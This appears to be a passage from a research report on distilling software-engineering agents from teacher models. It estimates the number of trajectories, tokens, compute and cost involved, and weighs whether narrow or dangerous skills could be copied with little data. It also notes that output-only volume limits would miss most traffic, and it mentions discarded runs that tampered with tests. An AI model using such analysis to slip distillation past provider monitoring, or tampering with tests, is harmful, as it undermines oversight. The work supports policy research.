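For larger amounts of data, the best available comparison is of one student, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, trained on different datasets. It scores 22.0% before this training. Training on trajectories from SWE-Gym raised its score to 54.8%. There were at most 12,190 of these trajectories, because Zhao and colleagues gave their teacher five attempts at each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks. Ahmad and colleagues report that the same student scored 56.0% in OpenHands after training on about 24,000 trajectories. With Scale-SWE's 71,498 trajectories, it scored 64.0%, or 59.2% in Ahmad and colleagues' rerun.

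Roughly 12,000 trajectories at most raised this student's score by 33 points, and about six times as many added another 4 to 9. The teachers, projects and test set-ups differ, so the exact slope means little. But the returns clearly diminish, and they do so in students that start much higher than Wang and colleagues' 7B model.

New trajectories help more when they cover something the student hasn't practised. Ahmad and colleagues compared training on their roughly 48,000 Python trajectories alone with training on their full set, which covers nine languages and is more than four times as large. On SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, the full set added only 3.2 points when the student reasoned at length before acting and 1.2 when it didn't. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other languages, it added about 14 points in both modes. A student meant only for Python would not have needed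 most of the extra trajectories.

### Better trajectories or more of them

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of tasks is always better. They ran the same teacher on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, then trained the same student model separately on the successful trajectories from each. SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks, but the student trained on it scored 54.6%, compared with 54.8% for the one trained on SWE-Gym, a difference of one issue. The student trained on Scale-SWE scored 64.0%.

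Zhao and colleagues conclude that real bugs are inherently better training material than synthetic ones produced in bulk. The tie between SWE-Gym and SWE-smith is good evidence that the number of tasks isn't decisive, but weaker evidence about realism, because SWE-Gym covers only 11 projects and SWE-smith's bugs are mostly logic errors. Scale-SWE is larger than SWE-Gym and covers far more projects, with a more even mix of bugs. Any of these differences could have produced its 9-point lead.

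Liang, Lyu and colleagues built their tasks from real software changes, keeping only those that made a failing test pass without breaking another. With the full datasets, their 7B student scored 17.4%, against 14.4% for one trained on an earlier synthetic collection, also called R2E-Gym. In a smaller experiment, they held the number of trajectories fixed by training the same 7B student separately on 400 successes from each collection, all by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores were 8.2% and 7.8%, a difference of two issues.

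Once the teacher and the number of trajectories were equal, the gap shrank from 3 points to 0.4, which is well within the margin of error. Liang, Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that their advantage comes from better tasks and not from a stronger teacher. The result seems to support the opposite conclusion, that the stronger teacher and the slightly larger dataset may have produced most of the original lead.

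Choosing tasks of the right difficulty worked better. *SWE-Master* ran its teachers between 3 and 12 times on each of 27,661 tasks, then dropped the tasks they always or never solved. A student trained on the filtered runs scored 57.8%, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of all the correct runs. But filtering takes more runs. With a minimum of three per task, *SWE-Master* needed at least 83,000 runs to get 12,567 trajectories, or more than six for each one it kept. Scale-SWE, which had no such filter, needed fewer than two.

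#### Four times as many runs

*From Patches to Trajectories* compares quality with quantity most directly. Every real issue comes with the developers' own fix, which most projects use only to check the tests. Here, a model uses the fix to work out what a solver would have to discover or produce on the way to it, typically 18 items per task. The teacher, which never sees the fix, then attempts the task a few steps at a time. At each stage, the system samples several continuations and may rewrite one step to steer the run towards a missing item. It keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress.

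A further check rejects any rewritten step that relies on information the agent hasn't yet found in that run. Without it, the training data would include steps where the agent jumps to the right file for no visible reason, and the student would learn to make similar jumps even though it lacks the hidden help. Removing this check lowered the student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%.

Because the method uses a lot of computing, the researchers also used a similar amount on additional ordinary runs. The comparison below uses Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher and the same 32B student throughout. The trajectory counts for the ordinary runs are calculated from the teacher's success rates on 2,126 tasks.

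| Training data | Trajectories | Computing to produce it | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary successes, one pass over the tasks | about 630 | 68 GPU-hours | 39.6% |
| Ordinary successes, four passes | about 730 | 272 GPU-hours | 43.2% |
| Curated, cut to the size of the one-pass set | about 630 | part of the full set below | 42.4% |
| Curated, full set | about 1,800 | 226 GPU-hours | 50.4% |

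Running the teacher four times on each task didn't close the gap, but it added only about 100 trajectories to the training set. This is because the teacher solved about 29% of the tasks in one pass and 34% within four, and the researchers kept only the shortest success for each task. The experiment shows that repeated sampling quickly runs out of new tasks to solve, but it didn't test the effect of four times as many different successes.

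The equal-sized comparison is a fairer test of quality, and curation added 2.8 points in it. For the other teacher-student pairs, curation added between 0.8 and 1.8 points. Moving from the reduced set to the full one added much more, 8.0 points for the first pair and between 5.6 and 9.8 for the others. The additional trajectories came from tasks that the teacher usually couldn't solve without steering. So most of the benefit came from having more trajectories, but on harder tasks that ordinary sampling would have missed.

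Yang and colleagues saw no such benefit from harder tasks, but their students scored below 14%, whereas the students here had already reached 35% to 40% from training on ordinary successes. The method needs a known solution to every task, which limits its use for distilling a skill cheaply. Past software bugs come with known solutions, but many other problems don't.

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 60,000 synthetic tasks. At every step, teachers propose several actions, and a checker with access to the planted bug's location selects the most useful one. Han and colleagues argue that raw scale isn't enough because ordinary successful trajectories contain so much redundant exploration. But they still built 60,000 tasks, so they evidently see selection as an addition to scale rather than a substitute.

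#### What the failures are worth

Rejection sampling may discard useful data. Of Ahmad and colleagues' trajectories, 65,244 fixed the issue, or about 31% (their paper gives 40.6%, which doesn't match its totals). A student trained on all the trajectories scored 2 to 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, and about 7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, than one trained only on the successes.

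Yang and colleagues found that successful runs beat a mixture of successful and failed runs, but they compared sets of equal size. Ahmad and colleagues added failed runs to their successful ones, which more than tripled the data. They had also removed the worst runs, including those that hit the turn limit, changed no code or tampered with the tests. Their result fits Shen and colleagues' view that a run can teach useful skills even if its patch is imperfect.

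Wang and colleagues got a compatible result with trajectories they hadn't tested. They asked a language model to compare each patch with the developers' fix and kept the 65% that matched or nearly matched. Students trained on this subset scored almost the same as students trained on everything, so the other 35% added little and did no visible harm. A developer without reliable tests can therefore get much of the benefit, and may need fewer teacher runs than the low success rates suggest.

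### The last points and the harder benchmark

For a student of about 30 billion parameters with a recent teacher, several hundred trajectories are enough for the first large gain. About 630 ordinary successful trajectories raised one such student's score from roughly 7% to 39.6%. About 1,800 carefully built trajectories nearly reached the mid-50s, and about 12,000 ordinary ones did reach them. Going from the mid-50s to the low 60s has usually taken tens of thousands more trajectories or a different kind of training.

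Students of this size have tended to stop at scores in the low 60s (percent), however much data was used. Ahmad and colleagues list SWE-Hero, a 32B student, at 62.2%, from a project that produced about 313,000 trajectories, most recorded without running any code. The *SWE-Master* student started from 12,567 trajectories and reached 61.4% after reinforcement learning. The teachers behind the largest dataset score 72.0% and 80.2% on the same benchmark issues, so flawed issues can't be the main obstacle.

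The students trail their teachers by more on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. Training on the 207,489 traces raised Ahmad and colleagues' best student from 28.4% to 36.8% on its 731 tasks, while the two teachers score 53.6% and 55.4%. The student closed half of its gap to the weaker teacher on SWE-bench Verified but only a third on SWE-bench Pro. Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro lower every model's score, but they don't explain why the teachers solve so many tasks that the student can't.

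The Scale-SWE student did worse. It scored about 60% on SWE-bench Verified, but Ahmad and colleagues couldn't get a meaningful score for it on SWE-bench Pro because it failed on most of the tasks. The scaffold may explain some of this, since the student had learned entirely from OpenHands runs and the SWE-bench Pro test used a version of SWE-agent. If so, the student's skill depends heavily on familiar tools and is narrower than its SWE-bench Verified score suggests.

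The students seem unable to keep making progress on a long task and get every detail of the fix right. When Liang, Lyu and colleagues examined their teachers' failed runs, they attributed only 8.7% to looking in the wrong place or finding just part of the bug. In another 75.7%, the patch failed a test, often because it missed an edge case, although the agent had usually found the right part of the code. If the teachers often fail at this stage, a dataset of their successes will contain few examples of how to get through it. The successful runs in *SWE-Master* also came mostly from tasks that took 20 to 60 turns, so the student saw relatively few long repairs.

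The fine-tuned *SWE-Master* student tended to submit early. Reinforcement learning led it to use much more of its 150-turn limit, running more commands and making more edits, and its score rose by 3.6 points without any new teacher trajectories.

Copying a teacher's written reasoning has been less successful. Ahmad and colleagues' student learned from MiniMax-M2.5 to reason at length before acting, and from Qwen3.5 to act more directly. It scored 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro when it acted directly and 33.4% when it reasoned at length first, although MiniMax-M2.5 is the slightly stronger teacher. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that a student needs much more training to reason well than to carry out the right actions. If so, the early gains that need little data come largely from learning how to work through a repair, and the judgment needed for harder repairs takes far more data or practice.

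## Does a narrower target need fewer examples?

Whether a narrower target needs fewer examples depends on what makes it narrow. A target can cover a single codebase, such as the web framework Django, a single type of task, such as writing tests, or a single professional domain, such as chemistry. A student model that fixes bugs in any program still has to work in unfamiliar codebases, while one that specializes in Django may have to fix bugs, write tests and answer questions about the code.

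Narrowing the target to a single codebase reduces the data needed, and the two best experiments suggest a reduction by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. There is less evidence on narrowing it to a type of task or a professional domain, and the results are more mixed.

### Copying one ability or all of them

The idea that a narrower target needs fewer examples predates coding agents. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA, an early family of open-weight models, to imitate ChatGPT. For "broad-coverage" imitation, they gathered nearly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output from the web. For "local" imitation, they targeted one benchmark, Natural Questions, which asks for short facts. They took ten questions from its validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with answers.

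| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad, nearly 90,000 examples | 10 | 15 |
| Local, 6,000 examples | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, so the local data closed 7 points of the 13B student's 11-point gap. Training on about 15 times as much broad data lowered the student's score. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a specific behaviour is far more feasible than matching a model overall.

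But the students may not have learned many facts from those 6,000 examples. The benchmark accepts only exact matches, so learning to answer in a few words raises a student's score, while learning to chat lowers it. Gudibande and colleagues blamed the losses on a clash between conversational training data and the benchmarks, and they saw fine-tuning mainly as a way to bring out knowledge the student already had. They also tried only one size of local dataset. Their experiment therefore shows that training data has to resemble the target, but not how much less data a narrow target needs.

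### SERA: thousands of trajectories from one codebase

To measure the saving, a researcher needs a lot of trajectories from one codebase. Planting bugs, as SWE-smith does, yields only as many tasks as the project's tests can detect. SERA, which the Allen Institute for AI released in January 2026, does without tests. Instead, the teacher works on each task twice:

1. **Original run.** The teacher gets a randomly chosen function and a vague message that there is a certain type of bug "downstream" of it. Shen and colleagues drew up 51 types, ranging from faulty state management to unclear code. There may be no such bug, but the teacher usually finds something to change. This produces a patch, P₁.
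2. **Description.** The teacher writes up its change as a pull request, with one from SWE-bench Verified as a model for the format.
3. **Repeat run.** The teacher starts again with only the description and the codebase, and tries to make the same change. This produces a second patch, P₂.
4. **Comparison.** A script calculates how much of the original patch the repeat run reproduced:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

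If the original patch has 10 changed lines and the repeat patch contains 6 of them plus 5 others, then r = 6/10 = 0.6. The 5 extra lines don't lower r. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory "hard-verified" if r is 1 and "soft-verified" if r is between 0 and 1.

This checks whether the teacher can reproduce its own change from a description, not whether the code works. Even this check was almost unnecessary. Shen and colleagues trained students on repeat runs selected at match thresholds from 0 (no check) to 1, and scores were similar at every size up to 7,400 trajectories. Original runs, which have no earlier patch to match, worked about as well. A developer can therefore specialise a student to a codebase with few or no tests. Correct code may start to matter once a student has learned to find its way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, but Shen and colleagues couldn't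 test that at their scale.

SERA shows the usual diminishing returns on general data from 121 codebases. The student, Qwen 3-32B, resolved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 33.5% after training on 400 trajectories, 39.7% on 3,000 and 46.6% on 16,000. Beyond the first 400, each doubling added about 2.5 points.

### The Django experiment

Shen and colleagues then used the method on Django, the mathematics library SymPy and the documentation tool Sphinx, which account for 231, 75 and 44 of the benchmark's 500 issues, respectively. For each codebase, they trained a separate student on 8,000 trajectories, of which 5,000 were original runs and 3,000 were repeat runs with r of at least 0.5. The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters.

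The Django experiment also varied the share of Django trajectories in the training data. When trained only on Django trajectories, the student matched its teacher's 51.2% on Django issues with about 8,000 of them. It still hadn't done so with 16,000 purely general trajectories, and the fitted curve suggests it would need about 25,000. Mixtures with 25% and 75% Django data fell in between, with more Django data giving better results. The advantage was already statistically significant at 1,500 trajectories.

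Shen and colleagues describe this as a 3.5-fold saving. Because returns diminish, a small gap in scores corresponds to a large gap in data. Without any filtering, the Django specialist was 4.3 points ahead of a student trained on 10,000 general trajectories. If each doubling of general data adds 2.5 points, closing that gap takes 4.3 / 2.5 ≈ 1.7 doublings, or about 3.3 times the data.

The other codebases make the case for specialisation look weaker:

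| Codebase | Specialist, unfiltered | Specialist, best filter | General student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 49.9% | 52.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% |
| SymPy | 46.7% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx | 32.3% | 37.1% | not reported | 43.5% |

On SymPy, general data was enough to match the teacher, and the unfiltered specialist did slightly worse. The specialist came out ahead only after Shen and colleagues dropped trajectories with patches of more than 40 lines. For Sphinx, they also had to drop trajectories with long tool outputs. The best filter differed between codebases, and they identified it from scores on the same issues they report results for, which probably inflates the specialists' scores a little. On general data, the same filters made no difference.

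It is also uncertain whether the Django student matched its teacher. Shen and colleagues ran every test with three random seeds and gave the match their lowest confidence rating because the error bars overlap. They gave their highest rating to the advantage of specialised over general data. The match also holds only when both models can read at most 32,000 tokens, the length at which the student trained. With 64,000, the teacher led by 2 points on Django, 8 on SymPy and 13 on Sphinx.

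Some of the benchmark's answers may also have leaked into the training data. The Django trajectories come from five snapshots spread over the years that the benchmark covers. Shen and colleagues used no information from the benchmark's Django issues, but the later snapshots must already contain the fixes for many of the earlier issues. A student could therefore have seen some of the repaired code during training, an advantage that general data wouldn't give it.

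#### What it cost

The headline price for a specialist is $1,300, including training. Shen and colleagues estimate 18.7 cents per trajectory when they run the teacher on rented hardware, including 5.6 cents for training the student. At that rate, 8,000 trajectories would cost about $1,500. The rate falls to 9.2 cents through the teacher's commercial API, or about $730 in total. Each trajectory takes about 35 requests, so 8,000 trajectories take roughly 280,000 exchanges.

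These figures count only the trajectories used in training. Shen and colleagues generated 46,000 to 54,000 for each codebase, and most were longer than the student's 32,000-token limit. They didn't need that many for a specialist, but a developer who wanted 8,000 good ones would probably have to generate considerably more than that.

They also calculate that SERA is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith for the same performance, but much of that gap comes from the choice of student. SERA reached 32.6% with Qwen 3, which starts at 24.4%, while SWE-smith used an older Qwen 2.5 model that probably started far lower. When both methods used the same student and teacher and 4,776 trajectories each, SERA's student scored 30.0% and SWE-smith's 25.3%.

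### Knowing Django or knowing how to fix software

A model trained to specialise in Django might have become better at fixing software in general, or it might have memorised where things are in Django. The difference hardly matters to someone who only works on Django. But a dangerous skill would usually have to work on targets the student model hasn't seen, so if the model mostly memorised Django, its result is weak evidence that such a skill can be copied with few examples.

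Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Spot*, using 4B students and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher. They avoided the snapshot problem by training only on code from before 2021 and testing on later issues. Each specialist trained on 8,000 trajectories from its own codebase, divided equally among explaining the design, filling in missing functions, fixing old bugs and writing tests that expose those bugs. Across seven codebases, the specialists resolved 19.3% of issues, compared with 14.9% for a general student trained on 8,000 SWE-smith trajectories from other projects.

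Each student had the same amount of data, but training specialists for seven codebases took about 56,000 trajectories in total. Specialisation saves data only for someone who cares about very few targets.

On Django, the specialist and the general student both resolved about 15 issues after 4,000 training examples. After 8,000, the specialist resolved 27 and the general student 16. Peng and colleagues put the saving in examples at 2.5 times, because the general student still hadn't caught up after 20,000. But the general student had already peaked at about 22 issues after 12,000, so the saving could also be put at 1.5 times. A plateau like this can produce even larger ratios. Another 4B model, trained on 400,000 SWE-smith trajectories, scored 18.8% across the seven codebases, slightly below the specialists trained on 8,000 each. Most of those 400,000 trajectories probably added very little.

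Some of the specialist's lead may have come from its variety of tasks, since the general student was trained only on bug fixing. When Peng and colleagues removed the test-writing trajectories from the Django specialist's data, its resolve rate fell from 24.3% to 16.1%, below the general student's 17.5%. Removing the bug-fixing trajectories lowered the rate by less than a percentage point. Each removal also cut the dataset by a quarter, but that can't explain the difference between their effects.

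There is good evidence that the specialist also stored facts about Django. Peng and colleagues told each student which files and functions to change. This raised the general student's score by 1.7 points but didn't help the specialist, which had apparently already learned where to look. Even with this help, the general student reached only 19.2%, so the specialist must have learned more than locations. The researchers also repeated the specialist's training with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters (here equal to about 5% of the model's). That specialist scored just 17.2%. They take this as a sign that the fully trained specialist had absorbed substantial knowledge of the codebase, which LoRA's added parameters had no room for.

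Its performance elsewhere points the same way:

| Student | Django | matplotlib | SymPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 17.5% | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Django specialist | 24.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Separate specialist for each codebase | 24.3% | 19.8% | 25.8% |
| One student trained on all three | 26.0% | 11.5% | 28.8% |

The Django specialist resolved fewer than half as many SymPy issues as the general student. The percentages imply only 22 SymPy issues and 32 from matplotlib, a plotting library, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, nothing here suggests that training on Django improved the student's general ability to fix software more than ordinary training would have. Training on three codebases together improved results on two of them and worsened results on the third, and Peng and colleagues can't yet predict when combining codebases will help or hurt.

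Other projects found smaller losses in general performance. Yang and colleagues trained a 7B student on 700 SWE-smith trajectories from a pre-2022 snapshot of SymPy and tested it on later SymPy issues. It resolved 21.2%, compared with 13.6% for a student trained on 700 trajectories from 100 codebases. Training their finished 32B student further on the same SymPy trajectories raised its score from 33.3% to 42.4%. General performance dropped slightly in both cases. The test had only 22 issues, so each gain amounts to about two issues. Bespoke Labs, a company that sells training data and tools, reports a 52% improvement on held-out tasks from fontTools, a font-handling library, with roughly unchanged scores on two general benchmarks.

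A little familiarity with a codebase doesn't seem to help. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of 500 trajectories in which the teacher had to find a function from a short description. Taking all 500 from the 12 codebases in SWE-bench gave no advantage on SWE-bench issues, and taking each from a different codebase gave better results than taking them all from seven large ones. But the SWE-bench set had only about 42 trajectories per codebase, far fewer than in the experiments where specialisation helped. With so little data, students probably learn more from seeing many ways to organise a project.

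All of these codebases are public, so the students had probably seen them long before fine-tuning. That familiarity can affect performance. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that when the recognisable names in well-known codebases were replaced, GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions about them fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash's barely changed. Both models needed considerably more steps. Fine-tuning on Django may therefore build on knowledge that a student wouldn't have of a private codebase, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested.

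### Narrowing the task or the domain

Restricting the type of task doesn't reliably save data. Xie and colleagues trained a 7B student on about 500 trajectories of one kind at a time, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Training on SWE-Gym's 491 repairs had brought the same model to 10.6%. With 500 trajectories of finding a function and writing a plan in the code, it reached 12.8%, even though these included no repairs. Newer teachers produced the function-finding runs, so this doesn't prove that function-finding is better training, but the data that matched the test exactly had no obvious advantage.

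The function-finding data did have to include a step in which the agent edits a file, as it does when fixing an issue. When Xie and colleagues removed that step and let the agent give its plan in a message instead, the student's performance on SWE-bench collapsed. Training on short programming puzzles, which don't involve searching through a codebase, didn't transfer well either.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at related ones. SWE-Gym's trajectories made the 32B student much better at fixing issues, but its score for writing tests fell from 9.0% to 2.8%. SWE-smith's larger set avoided this loss. The loss is acceptable if a developer wants only bug fixes, but not if they want the model to do a whole job made up of different steps.

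The available results for professional domains give more evidence about the choice of data than about its quantity. In one study, a larger teacher and a narrow subject were not enough to make the data useful. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) used a 14B model to supply chemistry examples for an 8B student. After training, one of the student's three chemistry scores was 6.5 points higher than before, but its in-domain and out-of-domain scores were 3.9 and 5.0 points lower.

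The smallest question set is in *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where a 3B student trained on 64 questions in one domain. It gained 7.3 points in mathematics, 6.3 in code and 6.8 in following instructions, most of what it gained from real data. However, the teacher scores the student's own answers during training, and the student can answer each question many times, so the number of exchanges can be much higher than 64. The result is therefore a poor guide to how few saved answers would be enough.

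### From a codebase to a dangerous skill

The Django experiment needed fewer examples because the target was known in advance and thousands of trajectories were collected from it. The same approach can reduce the examples needed for some strategically valuable uses, such as a company training a model to work on its own software. But a skill that has to work on unfamiliar systems is broad, however specific the task sounds, and the evidence favours training it on many codebases.

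Matching GLM-4.5-Air is also a modest achievement. Shen and colleagues rate it as about equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost a year old when SERA came out. Under the same test conditions, GLM-4.5-Air resolved 50.5% of SWE-bench Verified, while the larger GLM-4.6 resolved 60.8%. Matching GLM-4.5-Air with 8,000 trajectories doesn't imply that another 8,000 would be enough to match GLM-4.6.

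A stronger teacher may not help when the dataset is small. When Shen and colleagues used GLM-4.6 to produce general training data, the student scored 47.1% with 16,000 trajectories, compared with 46.6% when the weaker GLM-4.5-Air was the teacher. GLM-4.6 pulled ahead only with larger datasets. Apparently, the student could learn the basics of working through a codebase from either model, but needed more data to learn whatever made GLM-4.6 better. If dangerous skills behave similarly, a student trained on a small dataset might learn the routine parts but miss the expertise that made the teacher worth copying. Nobody has tested whether a narrower target changes this.

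GLM-4.5-Air also shows all of its reasoning, which closed models often hide. Trained on 4,200 of its trajectories, the student scored 41.0%. When the reasoning was removed from the trajectories, leaving only the tool calls, the student scored 23.0%, slightly below its score before training.

A decisive experiment would use the same teacher, student, scaffold and filtering, and vary only how narrow the training data is. It would measure how many trajectories, including discarded runs, each student needs to reach the same score. It would test the narrow and broad students on systems neither had seen, so that memorized facts couldn't be mistaken for skill. It would also need a teacher near the frontier and students with different starting abilities.

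Shen and colleagues come closest to testing this for a single codebase. They use one teacher, one student and a controlled mix of data, but the codebase is public and the teacher is modest. Peng and colleagues add a strict time cutoff and tests on other codebases, but they change the types of task along with the codebase. No one appears to have run the experiment for a portable skill, so the claim that a narrow dangerous skill needs little data still rests largely on analogy with results like these.

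## How much text, money and computing does a narrow skill take?

A second premise of the argument against volume limits is that a small dataset requires little computing and few queries. SWE-Gym is a good test of this premise because it is one of the smallest datasets to produce a clear gain, and Pan and colleagues published figures for the failed runs as well as the successful ones.

### The text that reaches the student

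SWE-Gym's training set of 491 trajectories averages about 19,000 tokens per trajectory, or about 9.3 million tokens in total. At four characters per token, that is roughly 40 megabytes of text.

To read or write one token, a model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of the two teachers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we assume 100 billion active parameters, the teacher's share comes to

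2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

A teacher ten times larger would need ten times as many.

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, because it also has to work out how each parameter should change. One pass over the data with a 32B student therefore takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about the same as the teacher's share. Pan and colleagues trained for up to five passes over the data, which took at most 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Both rules of thumb leave out attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, but it adds little for texts of this length.

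Shen and colleagues put the cost of training their 32B student at 5.6 cents per trajectory, which can be used to convert operations into time. At their price of $2 an hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip, 5.6 cents buys about 100 seconds of computing. Three passes over a 32,000-token trajectory take about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the chip performed nearly 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would need less than three hours for the teacher's share of SWE-Gym and about half a day for the student's training.

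### What the kept text hides

The sum so far covers only successful runs. The teachers also produced 5,557 failed runs, averaging about 17,200 tokens each. Including them raises the total from 9.3 million tokens to 105 million, and the teachers' share of the computing to 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The scaffold also resends the whole history at every turn. If a run grows evenly to T tokens over n turns, the teacher processes about T × (n + 1)/2 tokens. For SWE-Gym's typical run, that is 19,000 × 20/2 = 190,000 tokens, or ten times the length of the finished trajectory. A provider can avoid most of this work by caching, or storing, the results of its earlier calculations. Without caching, the whole project would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about a hundred times the first estimate and would take 12 days on one H100.

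Counting only the tokens the teacher wrote would give a much smaller figure. Shen and colleagues measured 100 of SWE-smith's trajectories and rescaled them to 32,000 tokens. On average, the teacher received 35 requests per trajectory, wrote 7,700 tokens, and read about 24,000 new ones, mostly tool results. It also received 749,000 tokens of repeated history. The teacher wrote about a quarter of the finished trajectory but only 1% of the tokens that passed through the API, so a limit on output alone would miss nearly all of the traffic. The estimates above still hold, because reading a new token takes about as many operations as writing one.

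Agents that use websites can also need much more input than output, because each request includes a description of the page. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes a 4B web agent whose training data took about 4,900 requests to the teacher. Those requests contained 26.3 million input tokens, and the teacher's visible output was 0.78 million tokens. The true totals are higher, because some prompts were lost and the logs left out hidden reasoning.

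### One project, many sizes

The number of exchanges a provider would see is roughly the number of kept trajectories times the turns per run, divided by the share of runs kept. SWE-Gym kept 491 trajectories of 19 turns, which contain about 9,300 exchanges. These were only 8% of the runs, and the failed runs were about as long as the successful ones, so the teacher models handled about 115,000 exchanges in total.

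SWE-smith made 17,906 attempts with a limit of 75 steps each, which allows at most 1.34 million exchanges. The real number must be lower, because the kept runs averaged only 29 steps. The total was about 520,000 if the failed runs were equally short, and about 1.05 million if every failed run hit the limit. The failed runs were probably longer than the kept ones, because in the data for *SWE-Master*, success became less likely as runs went on.

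| Unit | SWE-Gym | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| Kept trajectories | 491 | 5,016 |
| All runs | 6,048 | 17,906 |
| Exchanges in kept trajectories | 9,300 | 145,000 |
| Exchanges in all runs | 115,000 | 520,000 to 1.05 million |
| Tokens the teacher wrote in kept trajectories | 2 million | 39 million |
| All tokens in kept trajectories | 9.3 million | 160 million |
| Tokens in all runs, including repeated history | 1 billion | 14 billion |

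The token figures for SWE-smith use Shen and colleagues' averages, and the 2 million for SWE-Gym assumes the same split between reading and writing.

SWE-Gym's size can thus be given as 491 examples or as a billion tokens. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) is unusual in tracking the kept text and the teacher's total cost separately. It points out that earlier studies of similar methods often left out the total cost or compared methods only by the number of trajectories kept.

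Its main experiment also suggests that developers could use far fewer teacher tokens than most projects have. After some ordinary training, the student attempts tasks alone. The teacher takes over partway through for a few steps, and the student learns from those steps. On command-line coding tasks, the final 8B student learned from 760 full demonstrations and 760 three-step takeovers. Other students trained only on full demonstrations, up to 15,209 of them, and the final student beat the best of these by about 5 points, though the margin of error was wide. The teacher cost 83% less, even counting another 760 demonstrations that only the first version of the student had used. On a question-answering benchmark, the saving was only 20%. The method needs continued access to the teacher.

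### Building the tasks

Building tasks for the teacher can take more computing than solving them. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 office tasks across 612 occupations, each with its own request and, usually, supporting files. Building a task took 11.7 million tokens on average, while the teacher's finished trajectory had 136,000.

That 86-fold gap is misleading because the larger figure, unlike the smaller one, appears to count the earlier history again at every turn. A 136,000-token trajectory with 57 turns comes to about 4 million tokens when counted that way, so building a task took roughly three times as many tokens as solving it. Zeng and colleagues built the tasks with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so if an outside company had owned the teacher, GLM-5.3, it would have seen only about a quarter of the tokens.

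Software tasks can be much cheaper to build because the code already exists. SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks cost $1,360, or less than 3 cents each. SWE-Gym needed little help from models, but its developers spent about 200 hours of their own time and 10,000 processor-core hours setting up and checking the old code. At an assumed $50 an hour, the labour alone would cost $10,000.

*CyberForge* (2026), a project that trains cybersecurity agents, falls between these cases. Collecting the teacher's trajectories cost $748, and generating the tasks brought the total to $1,032. The total would have been an estimated $1,237 if all the model use had been bought from hosted services.

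### What a trajectory costs

API providers charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. Output usually costs four to five times as much as new input, and cached input about a tenth as much. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prices per million tokens, the average SWE-smith run works out as

(24,300 × $3 + 749,000 × $0.30 + 7,700 × $15) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.41

Repeated history makes up more than half of that cost, even at the cached price.

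The cheapest examples are simulated conversations in which an agent calls tools. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) puts the cost at about 1.5 cents per conversation, or $75 for 5,000, with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. An earlier project used GPT-4, which cost about 13 times as much per token. At that price, the same 5,000 conversations would have cost about $1,000.

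| Example | Teacher | Cost of teacher output per example | Includes rejected runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling conversation | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5¢ | Yes |
| Software run | GLM-4.5-Air, through its API | 3.6¢ | No |
| Software run | GLM-4.6, through its API | 11.4¢ | No |
| Software run | GLM-4.5-Air, on rented chips | 13.1¢ | No |
| SWE-smith run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41¢ | No |
| SWE-smith run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.47 | Yes |

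The four figures that leave out rejected runs come from Shen and colleagues' cost estimates. The last row spreads the cost of all 17,906 attempts over the 5,016 kept trajectories. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the attempts cost about $7,400 in total. Yang and colleagues limited each run to $2, so the total can't have exceeded $36,000.

Price is a poor measure of volume because it varies widely between models and over time. Pan and colleagues wrote that a software task usually cost $1 or more with the best models of the time. SWE-Gym's 6,048 runs would have cost about $6,000 at $1 per run, or $12 for each kept trajectory. The same number of tokens would cost about $70 at GLM-4.5-Air's API prices.

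### Learning without a teacher

Reinforcement learning needs no exchanges with a stronger model, because the student generates its own data, but it usually needs much more computing. Shen and colleagues compared their method with two such projects, which also trained Qwen 3-32B to fix software:

| Method | H100-hours | Cost | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 3,000 trajectories | about 280 | $560 | 39.7% |
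| Reinforcement learning, SkyRL-Agent | 4,601 | $9,202 | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSWE | 9,180 | $18,360 | 42.2% |

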